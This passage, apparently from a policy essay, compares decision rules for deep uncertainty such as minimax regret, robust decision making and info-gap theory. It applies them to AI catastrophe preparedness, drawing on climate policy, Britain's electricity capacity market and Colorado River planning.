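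Stoye's axioms don't prove that planners ought to use minimax regret, since someone can reject one of them. But they clarify the choice for a planner without probabilities, who can let rejected options influence the decision, as minimax regret does, or let an irrelevant coin toss influence it, as the worst-case rule does. The first problem seems easier to accept in AI preparedness, because other people can inspect the list of options.

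Manski gives a more practical defence for cases where no set of probabilities is credible. Regret measures how far a choice falls short of the best one available, and therefore how much harm the planner's ignorance could do. It puts mistaken action and mistaken inaction on the same scale. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) interprets the largest regret differently, as the most compensation a policymaker might have to pay for not choosing the best policy.

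Regret can also justify splitting a programme between two methods. Suppose method A would keep between 40% and 60% of hospitals working during a cyberattack, and method B between 20% and 90%. The worst-case rule uses A everywhere, because 40% is better than 20%. Using A everywhere risks a regret of 50 percentage points, and using B everywhere risks 40. If the lower and upper limits are L and U, Manski's formula for the share of hospitals that should use B is

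(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)].

Here it equals 50/90, or about 56%, and the largest regret falls to about 22 points. Splitting works because the hospitals can succeed or fail separately. It would give much less protection against loss of control, which a single failure at one developer might cause.

*Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (2026) studies policymakers who rely on imprecise estimates of a policy's effects, and gives conditions under which doing nothing is the only choice that minimises the largest regret. In the paper's simpler examples, using the estimates more cautiously does substantially better than doing nothing in most cases, and its worst result is often not much worse than that of doing nothing. Minimising the largest regret can therefore still be a poor choice in most situations a planner is likely to face.

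### When large climate losses justify action

Climate economists have used minimax regret for decisions that resemble the planner's choice about AI. Clarke (2015), in *Climate policy decisions under uncertainty*, considers a policy that costs C and might prevent a loss of L. There are three possible futures:

| Regret | Policy prevents the loss | No severe climate change | Policy fails |
|---|---|---|---|
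| Act | 0 | C | C |
| Do nothing | L − C | 0 | 0 |

If the policy could fail, the worst-case rule always recommends doing nothing, because paying for the policy and suffering the damage anyway is worse than suffering the damage alone. The rule that seemed to demand extreme precaution now forbids even a cheap and promising one. Minimax regret recommends acting if L − C is greater than C, or

L > 2C.

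Minimising the largest regret means the planner should act if the possible loss is more than twice the cost of preventing it, or equivalently if the policy's break-even probability is below 50%. In the table of losses, the targeted programme passes this test easily, because it costs 9 units more than monitoring and prevents 409 more units of damage in a catastrophe. The maximum programme fails, because it costs 290 units more than the targeted programme and prevents only 390 more units of damage.

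The condition is easy to apply, but it offers no protection against Pascal's mugging. If the mugger promises slightly more than twice the contents of the wallet, the method recommends handing it over, however unlikely the payment is. Clarke acknowledges that the method still relies partly on probabilities, because choosing which futures are plausible enough to include requires some kind of threshold. For AI, the test for admitting scenarios has to provide that threshold.

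### Choosing an emissions policy across 100 models

A much larger study, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026), applied minimax regret to 100 scenarios. It used models that compare the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from warming. Experts disagree about how to build these models, so the study combined five projections of population, growth and emissions with two climate models, two models of the cost of cutting emissions and five models of climate damage.

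The team calculated the best path of emissions cuts for each version, tested each of the 100 paths in all 100 futures, and chose the path whose largest regret was smallest. That path reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, earlier than about 80% of the paths. Its peak warming averages 2.2°C and ranges from 1.8°C to 2.6°C, depending on the future. Across all 100 paths, peak warming reaches as much as 5°C.

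The path is strict because emitting too much leads to far more regret than emitting too little. When a path emitted about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than was best for the future that occurred, the average regret was about four times as high as when it emitted 500 billion tonnes too little. The largest regret was about 15 times as high. The worst cases came from models in which warming persistently slows economic growth.

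Rennels and colleagues also calculated the path with the best average result when all 100 futures count equally. It reaches zero nearly 30 years later, which they take as evidence that aversion to regret leads to faster cuts. However, the candidate with the smallest *average* regret also reached zero in 2050. With equal weights, the path with the smallest average regret must also have the best average result, for the reason given in Anderson and Zachary's proof, so the two searches should have found the same path. They differed because the team searched only the 100 candidates for the smallest average regret, but searched all feasible paths for the best average result. The gap of nearly 30 years therefore seems to be due at least as much to the list of candidates as to regret. Adding the slower path to the candidates and calculating its largest regret would help to settle the question.

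The list of futures may also favour fast cuts. It includes five quite different models of climate damage, but its two models of the cost of cutting emissions differ mainly in how soon people can remove carbon dioxide from the air. The list therefore includes almost no futures in which fast cuts are far more expensive than expected, and the strict path could have large regrets in those futures. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge that they had few cost models to choose from. They also left out some climate tipping points, and including these could strengthen the case for fast cuts. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, reports that including five interacting tipping points raised one estimate of the initial damage from an extra tonne of carbon nearly eightfold.

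### Who writes the lists

Whoever writes the lists of options and scenarios for AI preparedness can determine the result by choosing what to include. An AI company could add a scenario in which a halt forfeits enormous medical benefits, and a group that wants a halt could add one with a worse catastrophe. Neither would have to say how likely its scenario is, so the result could look neutral to people who saw only the final choice.

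A planner should therefore let people who expect opposite mistakes contribute to both the list of options and the list of scenarios, and hold their entries to the same standard of evidence. The best figure in each column needs the closest checking, because every other regret in the column is calculated from it, even if the option it belongs to would never be chosen. The planner should then repeat the calculation leaving out each option and each scenario in turn, which takes a few minutes for a small table, and publish every case in which the choice changes.

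If one doubtful scenario decides the result, the planner can reduce its influence without deleting it. Halpern and Leung propose multiplying regrets by weights between 0 and 1 that reflect how seriously to take each view of the probabilities. If the table includes the extreme catastrophe and everything else has full weight, the planner keeps the targeted programme as long as the catastrophe's weight is below about 0.3. Debating whether 0.3 is too high a weight is more useful than debating whether the scenario belongs in the table.

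Weights can also change as evidence arrives. In Halpern and Leung's example, a delivery robot has dropped 1,000 cupcakes and doesn't know whether it broke one or ten. If it learns that the first 100 are intact, the weight on ten broken cupcakes falls from 1 to about 0.39, because that result is much less likely if ten are broken. This method assumes that the source of the evidence stays the same. AI systems change with every release, so a good safety record for one model should reduce the weight on a catastrophe caused by its successor by much less.

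The planner also has to decide which measures to put in the same table. Anderson and Zachary describe two identical, independent projects, each of which wastes 3 units in one scenario and prevents a loss of 4 in the other. If two departments each consider one project, both projects go ahead, because doing a project risks a regret of 3 and skipping it risks 4. A single planner considering them together would do only one, because that risks a regret of 4, while doing both risks 6 and doing neither risks 8. Measures that guard against the same catastrophe and draw on the same budget should therefore go in one table, even if different departments would carry them out.

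## What happened when Britain bought electricity capacity by minimax regret

Since 2014, the operator of Britain's electricity grid has used minimax regret to recommend how much capacity the country should pay to keep available. Outside experts publish a review of every recommendation, and the costs of buying too much or too little are both measured in pounds. The record therefore shows whether the rule's weaknesses, such as its dependence on which scenarios are included, matter in practice.

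### How the capacity market sets its target

The capacity market pays for electricity capacity to be available when supply is tight, such as on a cold day with little wind. This capacity can come from power stations, batteries, cables to other countries or customers who can cut their demand. DESNZ, the government's energy department, describes the auctions in its *Capacity Market Statutory Five-year Review 2019* (2024). The government buys most of the capacity four years ahead and tops it up one year ahead. The price starts at £75 per kilowatt per year and falls until the capacity still on offer matches the amount the government wants. Every successful bidder receives that final price and faces penalties for failing to deliver in an emergency.

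The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the grid, recommends how much capacity to buy. An independent panel of experts checks the analysis, and a minister decides. All of them work with a legal standard of 3 hours' expected *loss of load* a year, meaning that supply would fall short of demand for an average of 3 hours a year. The count starts when NESO has to take emergency measures, such as reducing the voltage slightly. These often avoid disconnecting anyone, so the standard does not mean 3 hours of blackouts.

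The regret calculation needs a price for each mistake. The Panel of Technical Experts (2016) gives these as £17,000 for each megawatt-hour of lost supply and £49 a year for each kilowatt of new capacity. A megawatt of capacity therefore costs £49,000 a year, and it is worth buying if people would otherwise go without it for more than about 2.9 hours a year (49,000/17,000). The 3-hour standard reflects this break-even point.

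As a simplified example, suppose the country needs 40 gigawatts (GW) in a mild scenario and 46 GW in a severe one. Each surplus gigawatt costs £49 million a year. Each missing gigawatt causes £147 million of lost supply (about 8.6 hours' worth), which is £98 million more than buying that gigawatt would have cost.

| Capacity bought (invented example) | Regret if mild (£ million a year) | Regret if severe (£ million a year) | Largest regret |
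|---|---|---|---|
| 40 GW | 0 | 588 | 588 |
| 42 GW | 98 | 392 | 392 |
| 44 GW | 196 | 196 | 196 |
| 46 GW | 294 | 0 | 294 |

Minimax regret selects 44 GW, two thirds of the way from the mild requirement to the severe one, because a missing gigawatt adds twice as much regret as a surplus one. In *CSNP*, a note on grid planning methods, Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025) likewise describe the real target as a weighted average of the best choices for the most optimistic and most pessimistic scenarios. Scenarios in between don't affect the target. If analysts replaced the severe scenario with one that needed 49 GW, the target would rise to 46 GW and cost another £98 million a year.

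If the severe scenario had a probability of only 10%, the target would still be 44 GW. The average regret would be £196 million a year, compared with £59 million for buying 40 GW.

### The scenarios that decided the answer

The Panel of Technical Experts (2015) called minimax regret the best way to reflect a conservative approach to risk. National Grid, which ran the electricity system at the time, then added more scenarios in which power stations closed or failed to deliver their promised capacity. The worst of these removed 2.3 GW. In 2016, the panel tested how much the extreme scenarios mattered. It reran the calculation for 2020/21, multiplying the regrets in these scenarios by weights below 100%, with the smallest weights on the mildest cases.

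| Change to the 2016 calculation | Target for 2020/21 (GW) |
|---|---|
| None | 49.5 |
| Weight of 50% on the worst non-delivery case | 48.9 |
| Weight of 33% | 48.6 |
| Weight of 15% | 48.1 |
| No non-delivery cases at all | 48.1 |
| Both prices cut by about a third | 49.3 |

At £49 per kilowatt, the 1.4 GW between the highest and lowest targets would cost about £69 million a year. Changing the prices made much less difference, because the panel cut both and kept their ratio at about 3 hours.

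National Grid replied that probabilities for such events are arbitrary and can soon prove wrong. When it was buying reserve capacity for 2016/17, it considered coal closures of up to 2.8 GW but refused to assign them a probability. Shortly afterwards, plans to close two coal stations were announced. This shows that the scenario was worth including, but not that it deserved full weight, because the announcement would not have proved a 30% estimate wrong either.

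The best evidence for the rule came from statisticians advising National Grid. According to the Panel of Technical Experts, they tried a range of probabilities and found that the target might differ from the minimax-regret result by about 0.4 GW in either direction, which is less than 1% of the total. Like Clarke, they recognised that listing the scenarios already involves judging their probability.

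NESO has since begun to make those judgements explicit. The Panel of Technical Experts' *Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) describes a gradual move from separate scenarios to probability distributions for demand, plant failures and other uncertainties. This leaves fewer scenarios in the regret calculation, which on its own would now give less security than in earlier years. NESO has added a premium to make up the difference. In 2026 it recommended buying 5.0 GW in the one-year-ahead auction for the winter of 2027/28, including a premium of 0.4 GW on top of the minimax-regret result. The Panel of Technical Experts' *Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2025* (2025) had supported a premium of the same size.

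The premium suggests that much of the earlier caution came from the list of scenarios, since the rule had not changed. The premium is also easier to debate than the list was, because a minister can ask whether the extra security is worth the money. At the assumed cost of new capacity, 0.4 GW comes to about £20 million a year.

Distributions also have problems. The Panel of Technical Experts found that NESO gave little information about how it chose them, handled correlated uncertainties, or represented extreme outcomes. The panel thinks the greatest risk of a long shortage comes from several cold, windless spells in one winter, and it warns that 34 years of weather records may not be enough to model this. It also reports that nobody has yet clearly worked out how to derive a recommendation from the distributions.

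### More security than the standard requires

Britain has consistently bought more security than the 3-hour standard calls for. DESNZ lists six years of the operator's forecasts, which range from 0.001 hours of lost load in 2018/19 to 0.3 hours in 2021/22. They total about 0.8 hours, compared with the 18 hours the standard would have allowed. By December 2024 the operator had never declared a system stress event, although it had issued 13 warnings of tight supply since 2019, six of them during the energy crisis of 2022. RSN Online's *Electricity Supply Expected To Remain Secure This Winter* (2026) reports that NESO expects a surplus of 5.5 GW for the winter of 2026/27, or 8.8% above peak demand.

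Some of this security looks expensive at the market's own prices. In 2024 the operator proposed buying 6.8 GW one year ahead, which would have reduced the expected loss of load to about 0.1 hours. At that level, the last megawatt prevents about £1,700 of lost supply a year but has an assumed cost of £49,000 in the regret calculation. In its *Report on the ESO Electricity Capacity Report 2024* (2024), the Panel of Technical Experts suggested about 6.5 GW instead. It was concerned about the cost to consumers and noted that the previous year's purchase already looked over-cautious.

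Two things weaken this criticism. The forecasts of lost load are correct on average only if the operator's central forecast is unbiased, and the extra capacity is partly insurance against an error in that forecast. Capacity has also often cost less than £49. NESO reports a price of £27.10 per kilowatt in the four-year-ahead auction of March 2026, and *Capacity Market auction prices continue declining as T-4 auction secures 40GW*, an article by the power company Drax, gives £5 for the latest one-year-ahead auction. At £5, a megawatt is worth buying if people would otherwise go without it for as little as 0.3 hours a year. However, all winners receive the same price, so a higher target can also raise the cost of every other megawatt in the auction.

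According to the Panel of Technical Experts, three reviews of the market, including the official five-year and ten-year reviews, have described the government's decisions as cost-effective. The evidence is stronger on security than on cost. Most respondents to DESNZ's call for evidence agreed that the market had met its objectives. When DESNZ asked about auction prices, the cost of the scheme and the value of lost load, almost 45% agreed with its statement and as many raised concerns. DESNZ was reviewing its own scheme, and about half of the 35 responses came from companies that provide capacity or from their trade associations.

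### Who takes the blame and who pays

The operator has a reason to recommend too much capacity. The Panel of Technical Experts points out that a blackout would do some damage to NESO's reputation, while consumers pay the whole cost of over-buying. The panel therefore presumes that any system operator will tend to buy slightly too much, and challenges NESO's assumptions accordingly. It says it has no evidence that NESO has "substantially exploited its privileged position".

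That finding is reassuring about serious abuse, but a small bias would be hard to detect, because surplus capacity keeps the lights on and so looks like success. The panel's terms of reference do not let it comment on value for money, and it has no say in how much risk the country should accept. It therefore judges each recommendation partly by whether it is consistent with earlier targets that ministers accepted. If those targets were too high, this check will tend to keep new ones too high.

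The panel has repeatedly asked the government to review the standard and the prices behind it, which are more than ten years old. In July 2026 the energy minister accepted NESO's 5.0 GW in full, along with a total of 41.4 GW for 2030/31, of which 0.5 GW is held back for the later top-up auction (Shanks 2026, *Security of Electricity Supply*). According to the law firm CMS's *Capacity Market reset*, the 3-hour standard and the £49 cost of new capacity both remain in place. The government keeps buying much more security than that legal standard requires.

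### Choosing which power lines to build

Britain has also used minimax regret to decide where to strengthen the electricity network. In the Network Options Assessment, planners compared packages of new lines and upgrades under four scenarios. The cost of each package was the cost of building it plus the cost of working around any remaining bottlenecks. The risk for consumers is that one unusual scenario leads planners to recommend a line that turns out not to be needed.

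NESO commissioned a review of the method for its next national network plan, the Centralised Strategic Network Plan. *CSNP* (Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025), the resulting report by the consultancy Frazer-Nash and the University of Edinburgh, concluded that minimax regret often gives a good answer but depends too much on the exact scenarios. The report uses the usual formula for regret, which compares each package with the cheapest in the same scenario, but its written description mistakenly compares a package with itself across scenarios.

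The review tested minimax regret on data from a past assessment with five possible reinforcements, A to E, which planners could combine in 32 ways. The rule selected all five. When Palmer and colleagues added £10 million to the cost of that package in one scenario, an increase of 0.04%, the rule dropped reinforcement D.

This result is less damaging than it sounds. If £10 million was a 0.04% increase, the total cost was about £25 billion, while the largest regret of the original choice was only £1.5 million. The packages were almost tied, so £10 million was enough to change their order, and choosing the wrong one would have cost very little.

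### Robust Bayesian analysis

Palmer and colleagues recommend replacing minimax regret with *robust Bayesian analysis*, which uses expected value but does not rely on one set of probabilities. It has four steps:

1. Estimate the cost of each package in each scenario.
2. Choose a set of probabilities for the scenarios and calculate each package's expected cost.
3. Repeat the calculation for many other sets of probabilities.
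4. Record how often each package is cheapest, how far it falls short when it is not, and which probabilities change the choice.

With the original costs, building all five reinforcements was best in 99.4% of the combinations of probabilities. After the £10 million increase, the package without D was best in 57%, and the package with all five was best in nearly all the others. Robust Bayesian analysis therefore favoured the same package as minimax regret both times. Its advantage was that it also showed how close the second decision was and what it depended on. When Palmer and colleagues assumed that the scenario with the higher cost was at least 40% likely, the share in which the package without D was best rose from 57% to 84%.

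A careful planner could have noticed the near-tie without using probabilities, by publishing the regrets along with the choice. After the increase, the maximum regrets of the two leading packages were about £8 million and £10 million.

The 57% is the share of tested combinations in which the package was cheapest, not the probability that the package is the right choice. That share depends on which probabilities the analyst tests, which matters a great deal for rare catastrophes. In the invented table of AI losses, if serious incidents never happen and the analyst tests every probability of catastrophe from 0 to 100%, the targeted programme has the lowest expected loss in 72% of the range, the maximum programme in 26% and basic monitoring in 2%. If the analyst tests only probabilities up to 3%, monitoring is best in 73% of the range and the maximum programme is never best. An AI planner should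 therefore justify the range before reporting any such percentage.

The review team shortlisted four methods and scored them on 16 criteria, giving the most weight to how easily people could explain the results. Robust Bayesian analysis came first and minimax regret second, ahead of stochastic optimisation, which needs specified probabilities, and info-gap theory, which looks for decisions that can withstand large errors. The weights came from a workshop and only seven survey responses from NESO. Zachary, one of the Edinburgh reviewers, had already published the proofs of the rule's defects with Anderson, so the review is not entirely independent evidence against it.

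In April 2026 the energy regulator, Ofgem, approved a new methodology for the network plan. Ofgem's *CSNP Methodology Approval Decision* (2026) assesses the methodology against NESO's licence conditions and Ofgem's guidance. The consultants' recommendation and Ofgem's approval are not enough to show that robust Bayesian analysis has replaced minimax regret. Ofgem's *Decision and Direction to National Energy System Operator Limited (NESO)* (2026) gives NESO until 15 December 2028 to publish the first plan, so nobody can judge the results yet. The capacity auctions still use minimax regret, together with the premium.

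### What AI planners can borrow

The incentive problem also applies to AI. A public agency responsible for preventing AI catastrophes would take much of the blame for one, but it would not bear the harm if a halt delayed medical advances. An AI developer has the opposite problem, because it pays for safeguards while much of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Neither should set the level of preparedness alone. Britain's division of the work between an operator, a review panel and a minister is a reasonable model, but an AI review panel should also be able to comment on value for money.

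AI planners could also repeat the panel's 2016 test by reducing the weight on the most extreme scenarios in steps and publishing how the recommendation changes. If they then want more protection than the calculation supports, they should add it openly and state its cost, as NESO now does with its premium. They could get the same protection by adding a frightening scenario to the list, but other people would find that much harder to notice.

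Britain's electricity planners get far more feedback than AI planners can expect. They compare forecasts with events every winter and can correct a four-year-ahead purchase in the top-up auction. DESNZ (2026) raised the top-up target for 2026/27 from 5.8 GW to 6.3 GW, partly because it expected some capacity not to arrive. NESO found that an average of 1.8 GW of capacity went missing between the two auctions over the last five years, so in 2026 it added 2 GW to its four-year-ahead recommendation. AI planners could collect similar records on cyberattacks and computer outages, but not on catastrophic loss of control.

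Power shortages are also much easier to price than AI catastrophes. They are usually limited, and in 2016 the Panel of Technical Experts expected a typical one to affect less than 1.5 GW of a peak demand of about 60 GW. Even so, experts disagree about the £17,000 figure. The first emergency measures cost much less than that, while losing electric heating in winter could cost more. Nobody has a comparable figure for an AI catastrophe, and the capacity target can depend heavily on it. In the example with requirements of 40 and 46 GW, the target is 44 GW if a missing gigawatt adds twice as much regret as a surplus one. If it adds 100 times as much, the target is 45.9 GW, almost what the severe scenario alone would require.

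Robust Bayesian analysis would face a similar difficulty in planning for loss of control, which involves much deeper uncertainty than planning a power grid. Dent and colleagues recommend it for the grid because planners there understand the possible futures fairly well and choose from a limited set of clearly defined options. The researchers see no need there for the methods that other fields use under deep uncertainty.

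## Testing a plan against many possible futures

Water planners in the American West need methods for deep uncertainty because nobody knows how much water their rivers will carry in thirty years. They test each plan in many simulated futures and look for the conditions under which it fails, rather than looking for the plan with the best average result.

### How robust decision making works

Researchers at RAND developed this method, *robust decision making*, around the turn of the millennium. RAND's *Water Planning For the Uncertain Future*, a guide for water managers, presents it as a cycle:

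1. Planners and the people affected agree on the goals, the available actions, the main uncertainties and a model that links them.
2. A computer runs each plan through many futures, each with its own set of assumptions.
3. Statistical software finds the conditions that a plan's failures have in common.
4. Planners compare what the plans achieve and what they cost.
5. They revise the plans, add futures that might break them, and start again.

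The third step is the main difference between this method and ordinary scenario planning. Suppose a health ministry tests its plan for a cyberattack in 1,000 simulated futures, and the plan fails in 200. The software finds that 160 of these failures occur among the 180 futures in which computers are down for more than ten days and most hospitals share a supplier. Those two conditions together cover 80% of the failures, and the plan fails in 89% of the futures that meet them. The ministry now knows what to fix without having estimated how likely such an attack is.

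Planners can save effort by testing only a few futures. RAND describes a study of the Pecos River in New Mexico that used five. The results were straightforward, but testing so few makes it hard to find the thresholds at which a plan starts to fail.

### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people in the south-western United States, as well as farms and cities in Mexico. Mexico and the seven American states on the river have rights to 16.5 million acre-feet of its water a year. (An acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot.) In 2010, the states and the Bureau of Reclamation began to study whether the river could supply enough water to meet those rights until 2060.

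The planners combined a wide range of river flows with six levels of demand and two sets of operating rules to make 23,508 futures. Some flows came from historical records, some from evidence about earlier climates and some from climate models. A computer model of the river and its 12 main reservoirs simulated each future month by month. They focused on two goals. The upstream states had to send the downstream states at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year, averaged over ten years, and the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, had to stay above an elevation of 1,000 feet.

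Existing policies failed in many of the futures. The downstream states were vulnerable if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. All the climate projections included at least 2°F of warming, and these conditions arose in them unless rain and snow increased by about 5%. Similar conditions had also occurred in the past, which made them plausible.

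The planners then designed four packages of measures, such as desalination, water reuse and conservation on farms. In the simulations, managers added measures one at a time, starting with the most cost-effective, whenever reservoir levels or recent flows fell below a set limit. In futures with declining supply, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5–7.5 billion a year. A package with more environmental measures cost about $5 billion but protected the lake less well. The fourth contained only the measures found in both the reliability-focused and environmental packages, which limited both its cost and what it could achieve. After the study, the states went ahead with the measures they were least likely to regret.

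In 2015, the researcher Evan Bloom extended the analysis and found that the measures in the study would probably be insufficient if the chance of a severe decline in supply was about 30% or more. Planners would then need more drastic changes, such as new ways of pricing water. As in a break-even calculation, the planners considered probability at the end, once they knew which probability mattered.

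The Bureau of Reclamation is now using the method to prepare rules for operating the river's reservoirs after 2026. It chose this method, which does not use probabilities, because scientists do not agree on how to assign them to future river flows. RiverWare (2026), the project behind the agency's modelling software, reports that the final analysis tests each proposal on 400 sequences of river flow. But testing cannot produce a good option if none exists, and the agency warns in its draft environmental impact statement, *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026), that in critically dry futures even large and unprecedented cuts in water use may not stabilise the reservoirs.

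### Deciding what is good enough

Planners have to define failure before they can find out when a plan fails. One way is to accept any plan that is good enough instead of searching for the best one, which the economist Herbert Simon called *satisficing*. In the table of losses, a planner can do this by setting the largest acceptable loss for each scenario. If the limits are 50 in the quiet future and 650 in a catastrophe, only the targeted programme passes, because monitoring loses 1000 in a catastrophe and the maximum programme loses 300 in the quiet future. If the planner lowers the catastrophe limit to 550, no plan passes. If the planner then raises the quiet limit to 300, the maximum programme passes and the targeted one still fails.

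The losses are the same in all three cases and only the planner's limits differ, so the value judgement is in the choice of limits. Setting a limit of 50 in the quiet future, for example, means judging how much society should pay for protection it may never need. Elected officials should set these limits, preferably before they know which programme will pass, so that no one can choose limits to suit a favourite programme.

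When no plan meets the limits, the planner can relax a limit or look for a better plan. Suppose engineers propose an expanded targeted programme that costs 30 units instead of 10 and prevents 55% of the damage in a catastrophe instead of 41%. It loses 30 units in the quiet future and about 480 in a catastrophe, so it meets even the stricter limits.

The expanded programme also leaves more room for error. The original programme exceeds the 650 limit if it prevents less than about 36% of the damage, only 5 percentage points below the estimate. The expanded programme exceeds the limit if it prevents less than about 38%, which is 17 points below its estimate. It costs 20 units more in the quiet future. But if every measure worked only half as well as expected, even the expanded programme would lose about 754 in a catastrophe, and the others would lose more. No plan on the list would then be good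 enough, as in the driest futures on the Colorado.

### Info-gap theory

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed *info-gap theory*, which also starts from a required standard. The planner makes a best estimate, then asks how wrong that estimate could be before each option falls below the standard. The planner chooses the option that can withstand the largest error.

Suppose the planner's best estimate of the probability of catastrophe is 1%, the probability of a serious incident is 5%, and the expected loss must not exceed 30. Monitoring meets this limit until the probability of catastrophe reaches about 2.6%, and the targeted programme meets it until about 3.3%, so the planner chooses the targeted programme. If the limit is 15, the planner chooses monitoring, because it meets the limit up to about 1.1%, while the targeted programme already exceeds it at 1%.

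The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that this method explores only the area near the initial estimate, which may be badly wrong when uncertainty is deep. Planners can widen the search indefinitely, but an option's score depends only on where it first fails. If the true probability is 20%, it hardly matters that one programme passed up to 3.3% and the other up to 2.6%. Info-gap theory is therefore more useful for computer outages, where planners can make a decent estimate, than for loss of control.

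### Is robustness a real rival to expected value?

Robust decision making may still rely on hidden probabilities, even though it does not depend on a single estimate. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine *robust satisficing*, a rule often used with robust decision making. The rule favours the plan that does acceptably well across the widest range of possibilities.

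Their main concern is how to measure "widest". Suppose plan A passes in 800 of 1,000 futures and plan B in 700. Choosing A because it passes in more futures is the same as maximizing expected value with every future equally likely, a pass worth 1 and a failure worth 0. If analysts then add 500 dry futures, and A passes in 200 of them and B in 400, B leads by 1,100 to 1,000, although nobody has learned anything new about the climate.

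A planner could instead count the *probabilities* under which each plan has an acceptable expected loss. This seems to require assigning probabilities to probabilities, and Savage pointed out that these can be averaged into a single ordinary probability. Someone who gives equal weight to a 1% and a 3% chance of catastrophe will act as if the chance were 2%.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible defence, though they are unsure how persuasive it is. If the evidence does not support any single probability, then no single probability in the range is the correct one, and measuring the range is not the same as assigning probabilities to it. The defence cannot justify counting futures, because exactly one future will occur.

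They are more positive about requiring a plan to be "good enough" instead of "best", and compare the two approaches to voting systems, with each probability in the range as a voter. Choosing the plan that is best under the most probabilities resembles an ordinary election, in which similar candidates can split the vote. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax combined with a subsidy and 40% prefer the tax alone. If two versions of the combined policy are on the ballot and split its support equally, each gets 30% and the tax alone wins with 40%. Satisficing resembles *approval voting*, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, so the two versions no longer split the vote.

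This advantage depends on fixed limits. Users of robust decision making often define "acceptable" as having a small regret, so the result again depends on irrelevant options. If a planner accepts any programme with a largest regret of 150 or less, the targeted programme passes with 100. Once someone proposes the permanent ban, the targeted programme's largest regret rises to 500 and it fails. With fixed limits of 50 and 650, proposing the ban makes no difference. Mogensen and Thorstad add that a catastrophe is bad whatever the alternatives were. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would still be a catastrophe if nobody could have prevented it, even though every option would then have zero regret.

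They reach no firm verdict on the rule and note that nobody can yet check whether it improves long-term decisions, because the results take so long to appear. Its usefulness depends on which part of the method a planner adopts. A planner can find the conditions under which a plan fails without using probabilities, but ranking plans by the share of futures they pass involves weighting those futures, and the planner should defend the weights openly. The planner should also defend the percentages used in robust Bayesian analysis.

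### Being cautious about a range of probabilities

The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve proposes a way to make caution explicit when the evidence supports only a range of probabilities. The planner calculates a policy's expected value at the worst and best ends of the range and combines them:

value = α × worst expected value + (1 − α) × best expected value.

If α is 0.5, both ends count equally. A value slightly above 0.5 represents modest caution, and at 1 only the worst end counts.

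Voorhoeve compares two treatments that would each raise a patient's lifetime wellbeing from 30 to 80 if they worked. The familiar one works half the time, so its expected value is 55. The new one works somewhere between 20% and 80% of the time, so its expected value lies between 40 and 70. If α, the weight on the lower value, is 0.6, the new treatment is worth 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 70, or 52. A health service could therefore reasonably prefer the familiar treatment, even if it cost slightly more.

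This kind of caution can also change the choice in the table of losses. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is between 0.1% and 3%, and the probability of a serious incident is 5%.

| Programme (invented losses) | Expected loss at 0.1% | Expected loss at 3% | Combined, α = 0.5 | Combined, α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic monitoring | 4.9 | 33.9 | 19.4 | 22.3 |
| Targeted programme | 11.3 | 28.5 | 19.9 | 21.6 |

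A neutral planner narrowly chooses monitoring, and a planner with α above about 0.54 chooses the targeted programme.

Voorhoeve argues that officials who lack precise probabilities can rationally be cautious and need not invent them. In experiments, many people avoid unknown odds, many are indifferent to them and few seek them out, so modest caution is a reasonable compromise for a government that acts for everyone. Such a government could spend more on a threat of unknown probability, such as a new pandemic, than on a comparable threat with well-known odds, such as traffic accidents. It would also have more reason to insure the people who would suffer most if things went badly.

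The proposal conflicts with the *sure-thing principle*, which holds that if two options give the same result when some event happens, that result should not affect the choice between them. Voorhoeve accepts this conflict because no rule satisfies every attractive principle at once. Mogensen and Thorstad object that formulas of this type ignore everything between the two ends of the range, so a policy gets no credit for doing well under moderate assumptions. The formula also gives a lot of influence to whoever sets the ends of the range, though an official who states both the range and α hides little about how the choice was made.

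### What researchers have tried with AI

Ziosi and colleagues report that the suitability of robust decision making for frontier AI remains largely untested. The fullest application is Sytsma's *Managing AI's Economic Future* (2025), which tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation in thousands of simulated futures and judged them by their effects on growth and inequality. All the best packages strongly encouraged firms to improve processes they had already automated. Sytsma describes robustness as the probability of achieving the desired outcomes across scenarios, which makes the move from counting futures to probability that worries Mogensen and Thorstad.

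For AI catastrophes, the closest attempt is a pilot by Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They applied the principles of robust decision making, but instead of using a simulation, they made their own ratings of how useful various government abilities would be in each of 28 scenarios. The scenarios cover cyberattack, biological misuse, loss of control and the use of AI to concentrate power. Within each kind, they varied three features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, to avoid including only familiar stories. An older American list of 15 national emergencies was narrower, with 12 involving terrorism.

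Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the five decision rules tested. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to change the outcome decisively. Mobilising institutions met that rule in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model met it in 32%, the highest share. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 abilities at once, so lacking any one of those 12 could make the whole response fail.

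Mengesha and colleagues treat these rankings as tentative. They rated only 13 of the 65 abilities on their list, each at most twice. The agreement between rules is also weaker evidence than it seems, because four of the five accept measures that are only moderately effective, so they would tend to favour similar ones. The scenarios have no explicit weights, and the researchers acknowledge that the contents of the library act as weights instead. Even so, their suggestion to name a lead institution in advance for each kind of crisis requires few resources and does not depend on the exact rankings.

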